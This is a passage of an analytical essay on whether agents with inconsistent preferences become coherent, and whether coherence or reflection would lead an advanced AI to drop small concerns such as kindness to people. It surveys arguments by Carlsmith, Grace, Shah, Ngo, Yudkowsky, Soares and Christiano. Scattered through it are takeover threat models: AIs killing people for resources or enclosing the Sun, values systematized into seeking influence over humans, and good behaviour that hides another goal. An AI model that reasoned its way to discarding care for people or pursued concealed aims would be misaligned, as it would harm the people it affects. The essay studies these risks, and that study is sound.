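The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the same kind of cycle to argue that becoming coherent means giving something up. Every way of breaking the cycle goes against one of the agent's real preferences, and the agent may care more about each of these than about the money it would lose. Tossing a coin would be less arbitrary, but the agent would still have to give something up. The many coherent agents it could become would all want the money, but it isn't any of them yet. Carlsmith also thinks the usual appeal to incentives is confused, because "you'll get more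 utility if you become coherent" makes no sense to an agent that has no utility function.

### Does one inconsistency spread to everything?

Grace has raised a more radical doubt. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars it has. It could buy two apples for $1 each and sell one for $2, ending up with an extra apple and the same amount of money. It could also sell two apples for $1 each and buy one back for $2, ending up an apple short. The agent is indifferent to each of these trades, and by combining them it can get from any whole number of apples and dollars to any other, so it seems to be implicitly indifferent between all such combinations. The same problem extends to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth one apple and also two.

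Grace compares this to logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent with inconsistent preferences can argue equally well that it would be better to become more coherent or less coherent. Losing money to a trader doesn't settle the question, because by the agent's own preferences the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements that it was happy to pay for. Grace asks why the agent should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

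The argument assumes that the agent accepts every consequence of its preferences. The agent is indifferent between $1 and $2 only if its indifference carries over from one trade to the next. Transitivity requires this, but the agent's preferences may not satisfy Transitivity. If it would choose $2 over $1 when offered both, it isn't indifferent between them, even if its attitude to apples implies indifference.

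The same is true of the building example. If the agent accepted every consequence of its cycle, it would have to regard Pond, Full and Cheap as equally good, since each is at least as preferred as the next around the cycle. It would then be consistent, but only because it had already made a drastic repair by giving up all three of its strict preferences. The agent that needs a repair still has those preferences.

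Grace noted that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and left open whether an inconsistency could stay within one region. It can, because an inconsistency spreads to another option only if a chain of "at least as preferred" comparisons leads from the cycle to that option and back. If the agent also prefers a fourth plan, Palace, to each of the other three, it would still rank Palace above them even if it accepted every consequence of the cycle.

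The indifference in Grace's example spreads so far because the agent regards both prices as fair no matter how much money it has. Suppose instead that there is only one apple, and that the agent regards both $1 and $2 as fair prices for it when it has less than $10 besides the apple, but only $2 when it has $10 or more. If the agent accepted every consequence of these preferences, it would be indifferent between all whole-dollar sums from $1 to $11, but it would still prefer $12 to any of them.

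Lotteries make it harder to contain a cycle. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. One lottery offers an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. Apples are better than oranges and pears are better than grapes, so the first lottery seems better than the second. But grapes are better than apples and oranges are better than pears, so the second also seems better than the first. Carlsmith expects many such problems for anyone who applies cyclic preferences throughout their decisions instead of patching particular cases as they come up.

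AI Impacts is more optimistic about becoming coherent. It says a creature that values red balls 12 times as much as blue ones is very similar to one that values them inconsistently, but a little less wasteful. But the agent with two prices for an apple could stop the waste equally well by adopting a consistent price of $1, $1.50 or $2.

### Preferences about preferences

An agent may also have preferences about what to prefer. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking but wish she didn't have that preference. Richard Jeffrey discussed such attitudes in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974), and the economist Amartya Sen wrote about meta-rankings, which rank whole preference rankings. In *Preference over preferences*, Ji takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to behave as if one held it.

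Suppose the agent in the building example would rather be the kind of agent that prefers Pond to Cheap. It then has a reason to choose Pond-first that doesn't come from comparing the finished buildings. But the agent must already have a preference of this kind. If it ranks the repairs only by the plans they lead to, it gets the original cycle.

A meta-ranking can also contain a cycle. The agent might prefer being generous to being prudent, being prudent to being thrifty, and being thrifty to being generous. It could appeal to preferences about its meta-rankings, but those could be cyclic too.

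In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) raises two objections to letting higher-order preferences decide. One is that they often change along with the preferences they are about. Someone might now approve of not wanting children and later, as a parent, approve of having wanted them. She would then need a third level of preferences to decide between her two second-level attitudes, and perhaps a fourth.

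The other objection is that higher-order preferences have no special authority. As with the wide-scope requirements that Broome favours, a person can resolve a conflict between a higher-order and a lower-order preference by changing either one. Someone who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little could come to value it or give up the wish. The philosopher Gary Watson similarly objected in 1975 that second-order desires only add to the number of competing desires.

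Pettigrew allows that stepping back might help someone notice that her preferences are cyclic and correct them. But she could notice a cycle without knowing how to break it. Pettigrew asks whether we would use someone's old values or her new ones to judge that reflection had improved her values. The question is about values that are already rational, but it is at least as hard to answer for an agent whose old preferences form a cycle and whose new ones depend on how she breaks it.

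Meta-rankings can also be very large. Ten options can be ranked without ties in more than 3.6 million ways, and a complete meta-ranking would have to order all of them. *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) reports that Sen thought it unrealistic to expect people to have a complete meta-ranking. The agent in the building example needs to rank only three repairs, but one with many overlapping cycles might need to rank thousands.

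### Ranking repairs by how much they change

Nana Noumi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by deriving the meta-ranking from the agent's preferences among the options. They mainly study how people judge rankings that others have chosen. For example, a manager ranks three job candidates a, b, c, but a colleague would have ranked them b, c, a. The two disagree about a and b, and about a and c. If the manager had chosen b, a, c, the two would have disagreed only about a and c, so the colleague should be less displeased with that ranking.

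In general, their method gives each kind of disagreement a cost and ranks other preferences by their total cost. They derive the method from three axioms:

- Independence: a disagreement about one pair counts the same whatever else the two rankings agree or disagree about.
- Disagreement aversion: if one ranking has all the disagreements of another and some more, it is worse.
- Symmetry: disagreements of the same type about the same pair count equally.

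The method works even if the agent's preferences are intransitive, because it ranks alternatives by a single number and so can't produce a cycle. An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore have a consistent ranking of repairs.

However, the axioms don't determine how heavily to penalize each change, so what happens to the pond depends on how change is measured, as it did when fitting a utility function. A reader of an early draft by niplav suggested letting meta-preferences set penalties for particular changes. To choose between the three repairs in the building example, the agent would need separate penalties for changing its preferences about ponds, materials and cost, and those could be as hard to settle as the original cycle.

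Disagreement aversion also puts an agent's current preferences first in the derived ranking, ahead of every repair, because they disagree least with themselves. Preferring the least change can help an agent choose between repairs once it has decided to make one, but it counts against making any.

### Judging by the consistent part

If only some of an agent's preferences are inconsistent, it could use the rest to judge repairs. Economists have proposed several ways to identify the consistent part. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, treats intransitive choices as the result of mistakes and shows that only one rule for inferring a person's true preferences has certain sensible properties. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, show that a person's preferences over risky prospects generally have a largest part that is transitive, satisfies Independence,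 and fits with the rest.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent with two relations. One contains the comparisons the agent finds easy, and is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The other contains the agent's choices between pairs, and is complete but may have cycles. The choices must agree with the easy comparisons and be transitive with respect to them. So if the agent easily judges X to be at least as good as Y, and would choose Y over Z, it must also be willing to choose X over Z.

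By this test, Pond over Full can't be an easy comparison, because the agent chooses Full over Cheap but isn't willing to choose Pond over Cheap. The same reasoning rules out Full over Cheap and Cheap over Pond, so the agent can't use any comparison in the cycle to judge the repairs.

Now suppose every plan can include a free bird box. The agent always prefers a plan with a box to the same plan without one, but boxes make no difference when it chooses between Pond, Full and Cheap. Its preference for boxes passes the test, since adding a box to a plan doesn't change whether the agent prefers that plan to either of the others.

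The consistent part of the agent's preferences therefore ranks some repairs. It ranks a Pond-first repair that keeps the preference for bird boxes above one that drops it, and the same holds for Full-first and Cheap-first repairs. It doesn't rank repairs that put different plans first. Whichever plan the agent ends up building, it has a reason to keep its preference for boxes, even though that preference is too weak to outweigh anything else. It has no such reason to keep its preference for Pond over Full, the strongest in the cycle.

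Whether a preference passes the test can depend on what else the agent could choose. The preference for Pond over Full would pass if they were the only plans, but it fails once Cheap is added, even if nobody ever builds Cheap.

Some preferences outside the cycle may also reflect the agent's concern for ponds. Suppose a grant would let the agent spare the pond and pay 100, the same as for Full. The agent prefers this plan to Full, and this preference passes the test. A repair that keeps this preference must leave the agent with some concern for ponds, but it can be tiny. For example, an agent that values sound materials at 10.5 and a pond at 0.1 would take the grant, but without it would still rank Full first, Cheap second and Pond last.

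The consistent part also gives a partial answer to Grace's question about why losing money should matter more than the improvements the agent paid for. In the building example, paying less for the same plan is always better, and this preference belongs to no cycle. An agent that starts with Cheap and goes round the cycle ends up with Cheap at 90.3. Cheap-first would have kept it at Cheap for 90, which is clearly better. Full-first would have left it with Full at 100.1 and Pond-first with Pond at 101.2, and the consistent part doesn't rank either against Cheap at 90.3. So, by the consistent part, only the repair that keeps the starting plan is clearly better than being money-pumped. If the agent had started with Pond, that repair would have been Pond-first.

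A reply in the forum discussion *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?* predicts that the coherent parts of an agent will prevail over the others because they achieve their purposes more efficiently. Even if this is true, a consistent part containing only preferences for bird boxes and lower prices wouldn't lead the agent to choose any particular plan.

### Which self should decide?

These methods all rely on preferences the agent has before the repair. Pettigrew asks whether that is appropriate when a choice will change what someone values. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work would suit her better. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits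 her now.

If all that mattered was how well each moment of her life satisfied the values she had at that moment, she would have to join the police, however much it changed her. If only her present values mattered, she could never justify moving away from them unless doing so served those same values. Pettigrew rejects both views and treats the person as a group of past, present and future selves. She should use her current beliefs about what will happen, and value each possible outcome s by a weighted average of her selves' utilities,

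U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where the weights add up to 1.

In the building example, suppose each future self's utilities run from 0 for its least favourite plan to 1 for its favourite. Each repair creates a self that ranks the resulting plan first, so all three repairs score 1 from those selves. The agent would be content with any repair it made, so its future approval gives it no reason to choose one over another. Pettigrew describes a novelist with the opposite problem. If she writes her book, her standards will rise and she'll wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, she'll wish she had.

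The present self has no utility function to put into the formula, so it can't break the tie, but a past self might. Suppose the agent once had consistent preferences that gave Pond a utility of 1, Full 0.6 and Cheap 0. With a weight of 0.2 on that past self, 0.8 on the future self and none on the present one, the repairs score as follows.

| Repair | From the past self | From the future self | Total |
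|---|---|---|---|
| Pond-first | 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 1 | 1 |
| Full-first | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 | 0.92 |
| Cheap-first | 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |

Any positive weight on this past self would favour Pond-first, but a past self that had liked Cheap best would favour Cheap-first. The result also depends on how the agent compares utilities between selves. If the self created by Full-first cared about buildings twice as much as the others, so that its utilities ran from 0 to 2, Full-first would score 1.72 and win. Pettigrew leaves the weights open in his general solution and discusses separately how much the past should count. If the agent gave its past no weight, or had always had cyclic preferences, the three repairs could score differently only because of the scale of the future selves' utilities.

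## Does coherence require a single goal?

If an agent ends up with coherent preferences, however it repaired them, a single utility function represents them all. That function can combine any number of concerns. The agent that scored building plans by cost, materials and ponds had three. It could add hundreds more, with any weights, and still be coherent, because each plan would still have one score.

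Arguments about the goals of advanced AI often conflate the claims that an agent is consistent, that it has one simple aim, and that it puts all its resources into its strongest aim. An agent with a thousand concerns can be consistent even though it has no simple aim. Someone who cares only about money is inconsistent if they make the usual choices in the Allais paradox.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) responds to an argument from coherence to disaster. Coherence arguments suggest modelling a very capable agent as an expected utility maximiser, and many people agree that such maximisers are dangerous, so disaster seems to follow. Shah replies that the familiar dangers come from agents that pursue goals or explicitly maximise a reward, and that the theorems don't imply that an agent will do either. Arbital's *Sufficiently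 optimized agents appear coherent* makes the narrower claim that strong, general optimisation should remove any incoherence that people could easily have predicted. That claim doesn't imply anything about how many goals remain.

People who expect AI systems to keep small concerns sometimes conflate coherence with simplicity too. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them for resources. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing people would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference about their survival could decide the matter. He thinks an AI might well have such a preference, partly because he suspects that most minds don't have "super coherent and simple preferences". His argument needs only the doubt about simplicity, because a perfectly coherent mind could still have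 many small concerns.

### How much a small concern receives

Suppose an agent gives a share x of its resources to a small concern and the rest to its main aim. The concern has a weight e, which is less than 1. If the value of each is proportional to what the agent spends on it, the total is

(1 − x) + e·x = 1 − (1 − e)·x.

Any increase in x lowers the total, so the best share is 0. The agent still has the concern and would devote to it anything that was useless for the main aim. If resources became more than 1/e times as productive when spent on the concern, the agent would switch everything to it.

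Now suppose that each extra unit adds less value than the one before, so that the total is

log(1 − x) + e·log(x).

Raising x slightly lowers the main aim's value at a rate of 1/(1 − x) and raises the concern's value at a rate of e/x. The best share is x = e/(1 + e), where these rates are equal. With square roots in place of logarithms, marginal value diminishes more slowly and the best share is e²/(1 + e²).

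| Weight of the concern | Share if value is linear | Share with square roots | Share with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| One millionth | 0 | About one trillionth | About one millionth |

Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. On that scale, an agent that gives a concern a weight of one millionth would spend about $100 million a year on it if value were logarithmic in resources, $100 if value were the square root of resources, and nothing if value were linear. All three agents can be coherent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one function over the others.

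The logarithmic agent needs one qualification. The logarithm of 0 is infinitely negative, so this agent would refuse any risk, however small, of leaving either aim with nothing, which violates Continuity. It is coherent only if no such option exists. Adding 1 to each amount removes the problem. If the agent has R units of resources, the total becomes

log(1 + R(1 − x)) + e·log(1 + R·x).

The agent now spends on the concern only if R is greater than 1/e − 1. With a weight of one millionth, it spends nothing when it has 1,000 units, about 1 unit when it has 2 million, and about 999 when it has a billion. Anyone who watched this agent only while it was poor would see no sign of the concern, except when the agent could satisfy it without spending anything.

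A concern can also survive alongside a linear main aim if a small amount of resources can satisfy it completely. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that a superintelligence would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight it could collect by leaving the Earth its share. Suppose the value an agent gets from its main aim is proportional to the light it collects, and it values sparing the Earth as much as a millionth of the total light. It would leave the Earth its light, because it values sparing the Earth about 2,200 times as much as the light it would give up. In the linear formula above, by contrast, every unit spent on the concern achieved less than it would have for the main aim, and no small amount could satisfy the concern.

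### Always wanting more

Yudkowsky nevertheless expects superintelligences to take the Sun's light, though he does not assume they would have a single goal. He imagines that training produces a utility function "with a hundred pieces". He argues that at least one piece could probably always be satisfied a little better with more energy, which would be enough to make the agent want to enclose the whole Sun.

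An agent can always want more energy without spending all of it on one aim. The logarithmic agent always wants more, but it still gives about a millionth of what it has to its small concern. If one of the hundred pieces were a concern for life on Earth, and the agent valued it more than the energy in the sunlight Earth needs, the agent would leave a gap for that light when it enclosed the Sun. Yudkowsky allows for this. He compares the light the agent would give up to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't hand $77 to a stranger just because he is rich, but he could spend it on a cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky's argument is about superintelligences that don't care about people at all.

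Yudkowsky also argues that an agent content with "enough" would be unstable, since one way to get enough is to build a second agent that maximises. This argument applies to an agent that stops seeking more at some level of success. An agent with diminishing returns never stops seeking more, so the argument gives it no reason to abandon its small concerns.

How well people fare under an AI depends only partly on the share of resources it devotes to them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI with some humanlike values from one that has all human values at a low weight. In the second case, they write, the human values would eventually guide the AI's actions once it had satisfied its other values. They then consider an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is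 for "free people getting what they want", and doubt that people would do well even if that preference received a millionth of the universe.

One reason is that its other preferences would interfere. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites. Another is that the preference could mean many things. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes. The formulas above leave out both problems because they treat the value of the concern as depending only on how much the agent spends on it. But an agent that spends its millionth on nematodes is no less coherent than one that spends it on people, so coherence doesn't determine which small concerns an AI would have.

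### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah argues that the bare fact that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't even show that it has goals. Take an agent's complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible history of the universe. For any history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy would score less, so the agent maximises U. The construction works for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list. It also works for the agent in the building example that pays 0.3 to go from Cheap back to Cheap, because U can give the highest score to the history with those three swaps. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home.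 If she wanted the trip, the airline hasn't money-pumped her.

The construction depends on scoring whole histories. A function that scored only the state of the world at a given moment couldn't favour going round the cycle, because the agent would end up with the same plan and less money. Shah agrees that the theorem can be more informative about such functions. But he says they can't capture everything people care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have one. Gustafsson's restriction on which parts of the past an agent may care about would rule out some of the stranger functions over histories, but it is an addition to the formal theory.

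Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and treats people's reasons for building goal-directed systems as a separate question. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because that function would have to be relatively simple.

He applies the same reasoning to the warning that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the function scores every history 1 or 0, and by mistake gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the result is only a stubbed toe. The warning makes sense for functions that get a high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but those are a small and unusual subset of all possible utility functions.

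### What a pressure towards coherence would select

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace proposes such a connection. She points out that coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviour more likely. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent.

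Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

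Grace describes three ways pressure toward coherence could act. The agent might reform itself, its designers or training process might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects reformed agents to want much the same things as before, but with less conflict between those wants, so they would waste less effort and pursue their goals more effectively. She offers these as plausible hypotheses and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that computers have sometimes taken far less time to do what took humans that long. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and says it doesn't apply to systems that have no preferences their own choices could thwart.

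Even a strong pressure toward coherence would only reduce conflict between aims, and an agent can have many aims that don't conflict. Grace mentions a company that expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its core business the next. It could stop the waste by leaving textiles or by committing to a permanent textile division. She also describes a couple sitting in a parked car because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. They could end the deadlock by always climbing, always swimming, or taking turns.

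Competition could select for more than coherence. If two perfectly coherent agents compete for resources and only one spends a millionth of its income on ponds, the other has slightly more to invest. Its advantage comes from not caring about ponds, since both agents are equally coherent.

Grace's creature, which values red balls inconsistently against blue ones, starts out indifferent to trading a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and Grace expects it to settle on twelve. It is easy to assume, without noticing, that the creature will keep that rate however many balls it has. If it does, it will exchange all its blue balls for red ones when the price is eleven, and all its red balls for blue ones when the price is thirteen. Its new preferences will be consistent, but it will collect only one colour at any price other than twelve.

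The creature could instead adopt the utility function log(red balls) + log(blue balls), provided it always has some of each. It would then value a red ball at about twelve blue ones when it had twelve times as many blue balls as red, and at fewer when blue balls were scarcer. Whatever the exchange rate, it would keep half the value of its collection in each colour. This function also removes the inconsistency, and the creature goes on collecting both colours. A pressure against waste favours either function over the original preferences, but not the constant rate over the varying one.

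## Does reflection favour simple values over small ones?

An agent that reflects on its values may want them to be simple as well as consistent. Coherence doesn't require simplicity, but the strongest argument that small concerns disappear relies on this preference for it. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how the preference might work in an AI. Ngo says an agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of other values that are simpler and apply more widely.

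### Absorbing old values into broader ones

Ngo starts from the history of science. Physicists, for example, came to regard Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists who systematize their beliefs weigh simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so an agent that systematizes them weighs simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values and goals one already has.

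Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, a value that covers many of those intuitions. This gives them clear answers where they had none, but also forces them to accept conclusions they find unattractive. He thinks it therefore appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In a milder case, someone who objects to many ways of harming nature comes to think of herself as an environmentalist. People rarely feel any urge to unify their tastes in food in this way.

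Ngo expects an AI's early values to be closely tied to whatever earned it rewards in training. An AI that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into a goal of gaining influence over humans, while one that valued human morality and coordination with other AIs might arrive at benevolence towards other agents. He therefore thinks systematization isn't always harmful but would be hard to predict or detect.

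An agent that absorbs a value into a broader one may stop following the original value when the two conflict. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Similarly, an agent that cared about ponds, woods and rivers might come to care about nature as a whole, and would then fill in a pond to save a larger wetland.

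### The value left over

A concern that fits into no broader value may be more likely to be discarded. Ngo describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose an AI learns to value resources in general, but its later training involves only money. Valuing money would then earn it just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one could disappear. Ngo suggests that something similar could happen after an agent has merged all its values but one. The leftover value would be disproportionately complex, so discarding it would greatly simplify the agent's values.

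For example, suppose an agent has ten values, each of which takes ten lines to describe. Nine are about different ways of keeping costs down, and the tenth is about sparing ponds. If the agent replaces the nine with a single ten-line value, the full description falls from 100 lines to 20, and the pond value's share of it rises from a tenth to half.

But dropping the pond value would save ten lines both before and after the merger, so an agent that weighs every line equally has no more reason to drop it afterwards. Ngo's suggestion works if the agent cares about the proportion of lines saved, or if the description of the pond value relied on concepts that disappeared along with the other nine.

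Complexity can also matter more than weight. Suppose an agent drops any value with a weight below 0.1 per line of description. It would drop a value with a weight of 2 that took 30 lines to describe, but keep one with a weight of 0.5 that took three lines. A sparsity penalty such as lasso, by contrast, removes small weights.

Ngo doubts that an AI would take simplicity to an extreme, for example by seeking to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Its earlier self would find that goal alien, and would resist the change if it were even roughly as conservative as people. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains and so have less need to simplify. He also thinks a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses. An AI that understands people well could represent "maximizing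 human flourishing" almost as simply as "maximizing power".

Favouring simple values could also remove a harmful goal. If an AI behaves well only because this helps it pursue a hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, it might be simpler for the AI to value good behaviour for its own sake. Ngo agrees that the whole account is very speculative.

### Why simplify at all?

One commenter on Ngo's post asked why the drive to systematize would override an agent's other values. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers a simpler value, W, that generates all three. It might use W as a shortcut when planning, but it has no reason to start caring about W instead. To replace X, Y and Z with W, the agent would have to value simplicity itself, strongly enough to override everything else it cares about. The commenter also pointed out that having no values at all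 would be simplest.

Ngo answered that an agent will systematize its values if it values simplicity, and he thinks most agents value it strongly. He added that an agent will also systematize if it has an incomplete understanding of the world and wants well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. He gives the example of people who would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley but wouldn't push someone onto the tracks, and who also think it makes no moral difference whether they act with a lever or with their hands. These views conflict, so anyone who holds them needs some way to decide.

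Wei Dai, another participant, asked why an agent in this position wouldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do. An agent that does this may end up with cyclic preferences, like the one in the building example. But it could become consistent and keep all its concerns by giving each a fixed weight. When the first commenter suggested adding up an agent's separate values in this way, Ngo objected that someone still has to choose the weights, and that the results in hard cases depend heavily on them. He is right, but an agent can choose weights without reducing its values to one.

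Reflection might even make values more complicated. A third commenter suggested that people can settle a conflict between two rules by adding an exception that gives one rule priority in that kind of situation. Chess players similarly add exceptions to their principles as they improve.

Dai also offered some explanations for why people simplify their moral views. Conscious reasoning can handle only so much complexity, philosophers gain status from elegant theories, and simple values are easier to show off. People may also carry over a preference for simplicity from their beliefs about the world, where it works well. Dai wasn't sure whether any of this applies to AI.

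The commenter who questioned the drive to systematize did see a reason to delete some weak values. Suppose someone loves money and power, and would also get a slight thrill from killing a person in public. If he expects money and power always to outweigh the thrill, considering it is a waste of effort, and he may as well train himself out of the urge. If the thrill would occasionally outweigh them, he could replace the urge with a version that arises only on those occasions.

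However, a concern that affects no choices today may matter later. With diminishing returns, an agent may spend nothing on a small concern while it is poor and start spending on it once it is rich. Deleting the concern while poor wouldn't change the agent's behaviour until it became rich, but an agent that expected to become rich would have a reason to keep the concern. So unless the agent misjudges its future, this kind of pruning won't remove a concern that would have mattered.

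### Fitting a curve to moral intuitions

Philosophers have a similar debate about why anyone should systematize their moral views. They often look for general principles that explain most of their intuitions about particular cases, then revise the intuitions that don't fit, much as a scientist might draw a smooth curve through scattered measurements. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can treat their intuitions as evidence about those facts. Carlsmith's *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* asks why someone who denies such facts should systematize their views too. In science, a simple curve is usually a better guide to the truth than one that passes through every point. If there are no objective moral facts to find, it isn't clear why anyone should revise an intuition to fit a simpler principle.

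For example, many people believe that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. As in the building example, they have to give up at least one of the three. An anti-realist could give up the third and treat nearby and distant children differently. Their principles would then be longer, but would fit the other two intuitions better.

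Carlsmith considers several reasons to prefer a simpler curve and finds them incomplete. A compact description of someone's values might help them predict their own choices, but they can ask themselves what they would choose. General principles might help in unfamiliar situations, but people often have intuitions about those situations too, and can deal with any others when they arise.

Some people may simply want their values to be systematic. Carlsmith quotes Soares, who says he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. But this is one preference among many, and Carlsmith doubts that it should outweigh what someone cares about in the world, such as suffering or death. An outright contradiction is different, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it. But people can have cyclic preferences, so they have to weigh a wish to satisfy Transitivity against everything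 else they want.

Carlsmith used to like the argument from money pumps, but now thinks some people rely on it too heavily. In real life, people are rarely led through a strict circle of trades, and someone who sees a pump coming can pick one option and stick to it. They may also decide that they would gain more from jogging or practising public speaking than from avoiding the remaining pumps. Carlsmith still thinks the argument has some force, but says it doesn't settle how much coherence is worth or which of many coherent agents to become. Since a complicated agent can be as coherent as a simple one, the argument gives no reason to choose the simple one.

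Carlsmith points out that if becoming coherent isn't a gain in power with no downside, there is less reason to expect an AI to make itself coherent. He guesses that the strongest arguments for expecting coherent AI will concern outside forces, such as training or commercial incentives.

In a second essay, *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith says his own reason for examining one's values is to understand what one is doing and take responsibility for it. He stresses that this doesn't mean simplifying oneself or getting rid of parts of oneself. In his main example, someone is horrified to hear about a dog in a cramped crate but feels little about a pig in similar conditions. These reactions best fit the theory that the person cares about whichever animals their culture values. The theory that they care about suffering is simpler but fits less well. Carlsmith thinks they can make the second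 theory true by choosing to act on it, even if they never feel much for pigs. In this case, adopting the simpler value strengthens a weak concern, the one for pigs.

Reflection can also lead away from a simple theory. Carlsmith remembers a friend who moved further from total utilitarianism, partly because of problems in applying ethics to infinite worlds. The friend now endorses what he calls the "it's a big mess" view and accepts several values at once.

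### What would an AI keep?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that reflects on its values to lose any small concern for people. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI would use its current preferences to decide how to change, as people do. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but people who think about what they want would usually rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. An AI, too, could understand exactly what its designers wanted it to value without wanting to value it.

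Yudkowsky and Soares give curiosity as an example of a value an AI might discard. Curiosity prompts an agent to explore before it can calculate what the information is worth. An AI that could do the calculation might decide it no longer needed the impulse and remove it. People value curiosity for its own sake, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI necessarily would. They think an AI might remove the beginnings of kindness in the same way.

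The comparison holds only if the AI is kind as a means to something else. If kindness was just a way to earn approval during training, the AI could replace it with an explicit calculation of when approval is useful. But if the AI wanted people to do well for their own sake, no calculation about its other goals could replace that. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. On reflection, it sees that having this goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it keeps the goal. An AI with a small concern for people would have the same kind of reason to keep that concern.

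An agent would have only a weak reason to keep a concern that had little weight, and keeping a concern uses resources. In a later discussion of the dispute, one participant argued that an AI would probably lose more just by working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity than it would gain by leaving it. That depends on how much the AI values people as well as on the resources the calculation takes. An agent that valued people at a millionth of everything it could own could justify a lot of calculation.

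Yudkowsky and Soares also stress the role of chance. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy back to a particular thought on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt that the thought would have had the same effect on another day. Small accidents in an AI's early reflection could similarly allow some odd preference to win out over the others. This makes an AI's final values hard to predict, but accidents could either favour or destroy a small concern for people. Such accidents are bad for people on balance only if few of the possible outcomes are good for them.

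In their supplement on whether AIs would care a little about humans, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mostly wouldn't expect a preference for free people getting what they want to survive reflection, even if a young AI had it. They also doubt that an AI would pick up this preference just because the idea is common in its training data. Picking up preferences from one's surroundings seems to them a human quirk that may have come from peer pressure and tribal life.

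### A trillionth part of kindness

Christiano thinks a much weaker assumption could be enough for people to survive. In an exchange with Soares, he used "kindness" to mean caring at least slightly that whatever weak agents exist get what they want. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on this, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He also sees almost no selection pressure against such a small amount of kindness, though he agrees that an AI would lose it if it were trained long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

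Part of his case is that a mind with many varied preferences is more likely to include a kind one. Suppose each preference independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind.

| Number of independent preferences | Chance that at least one is kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
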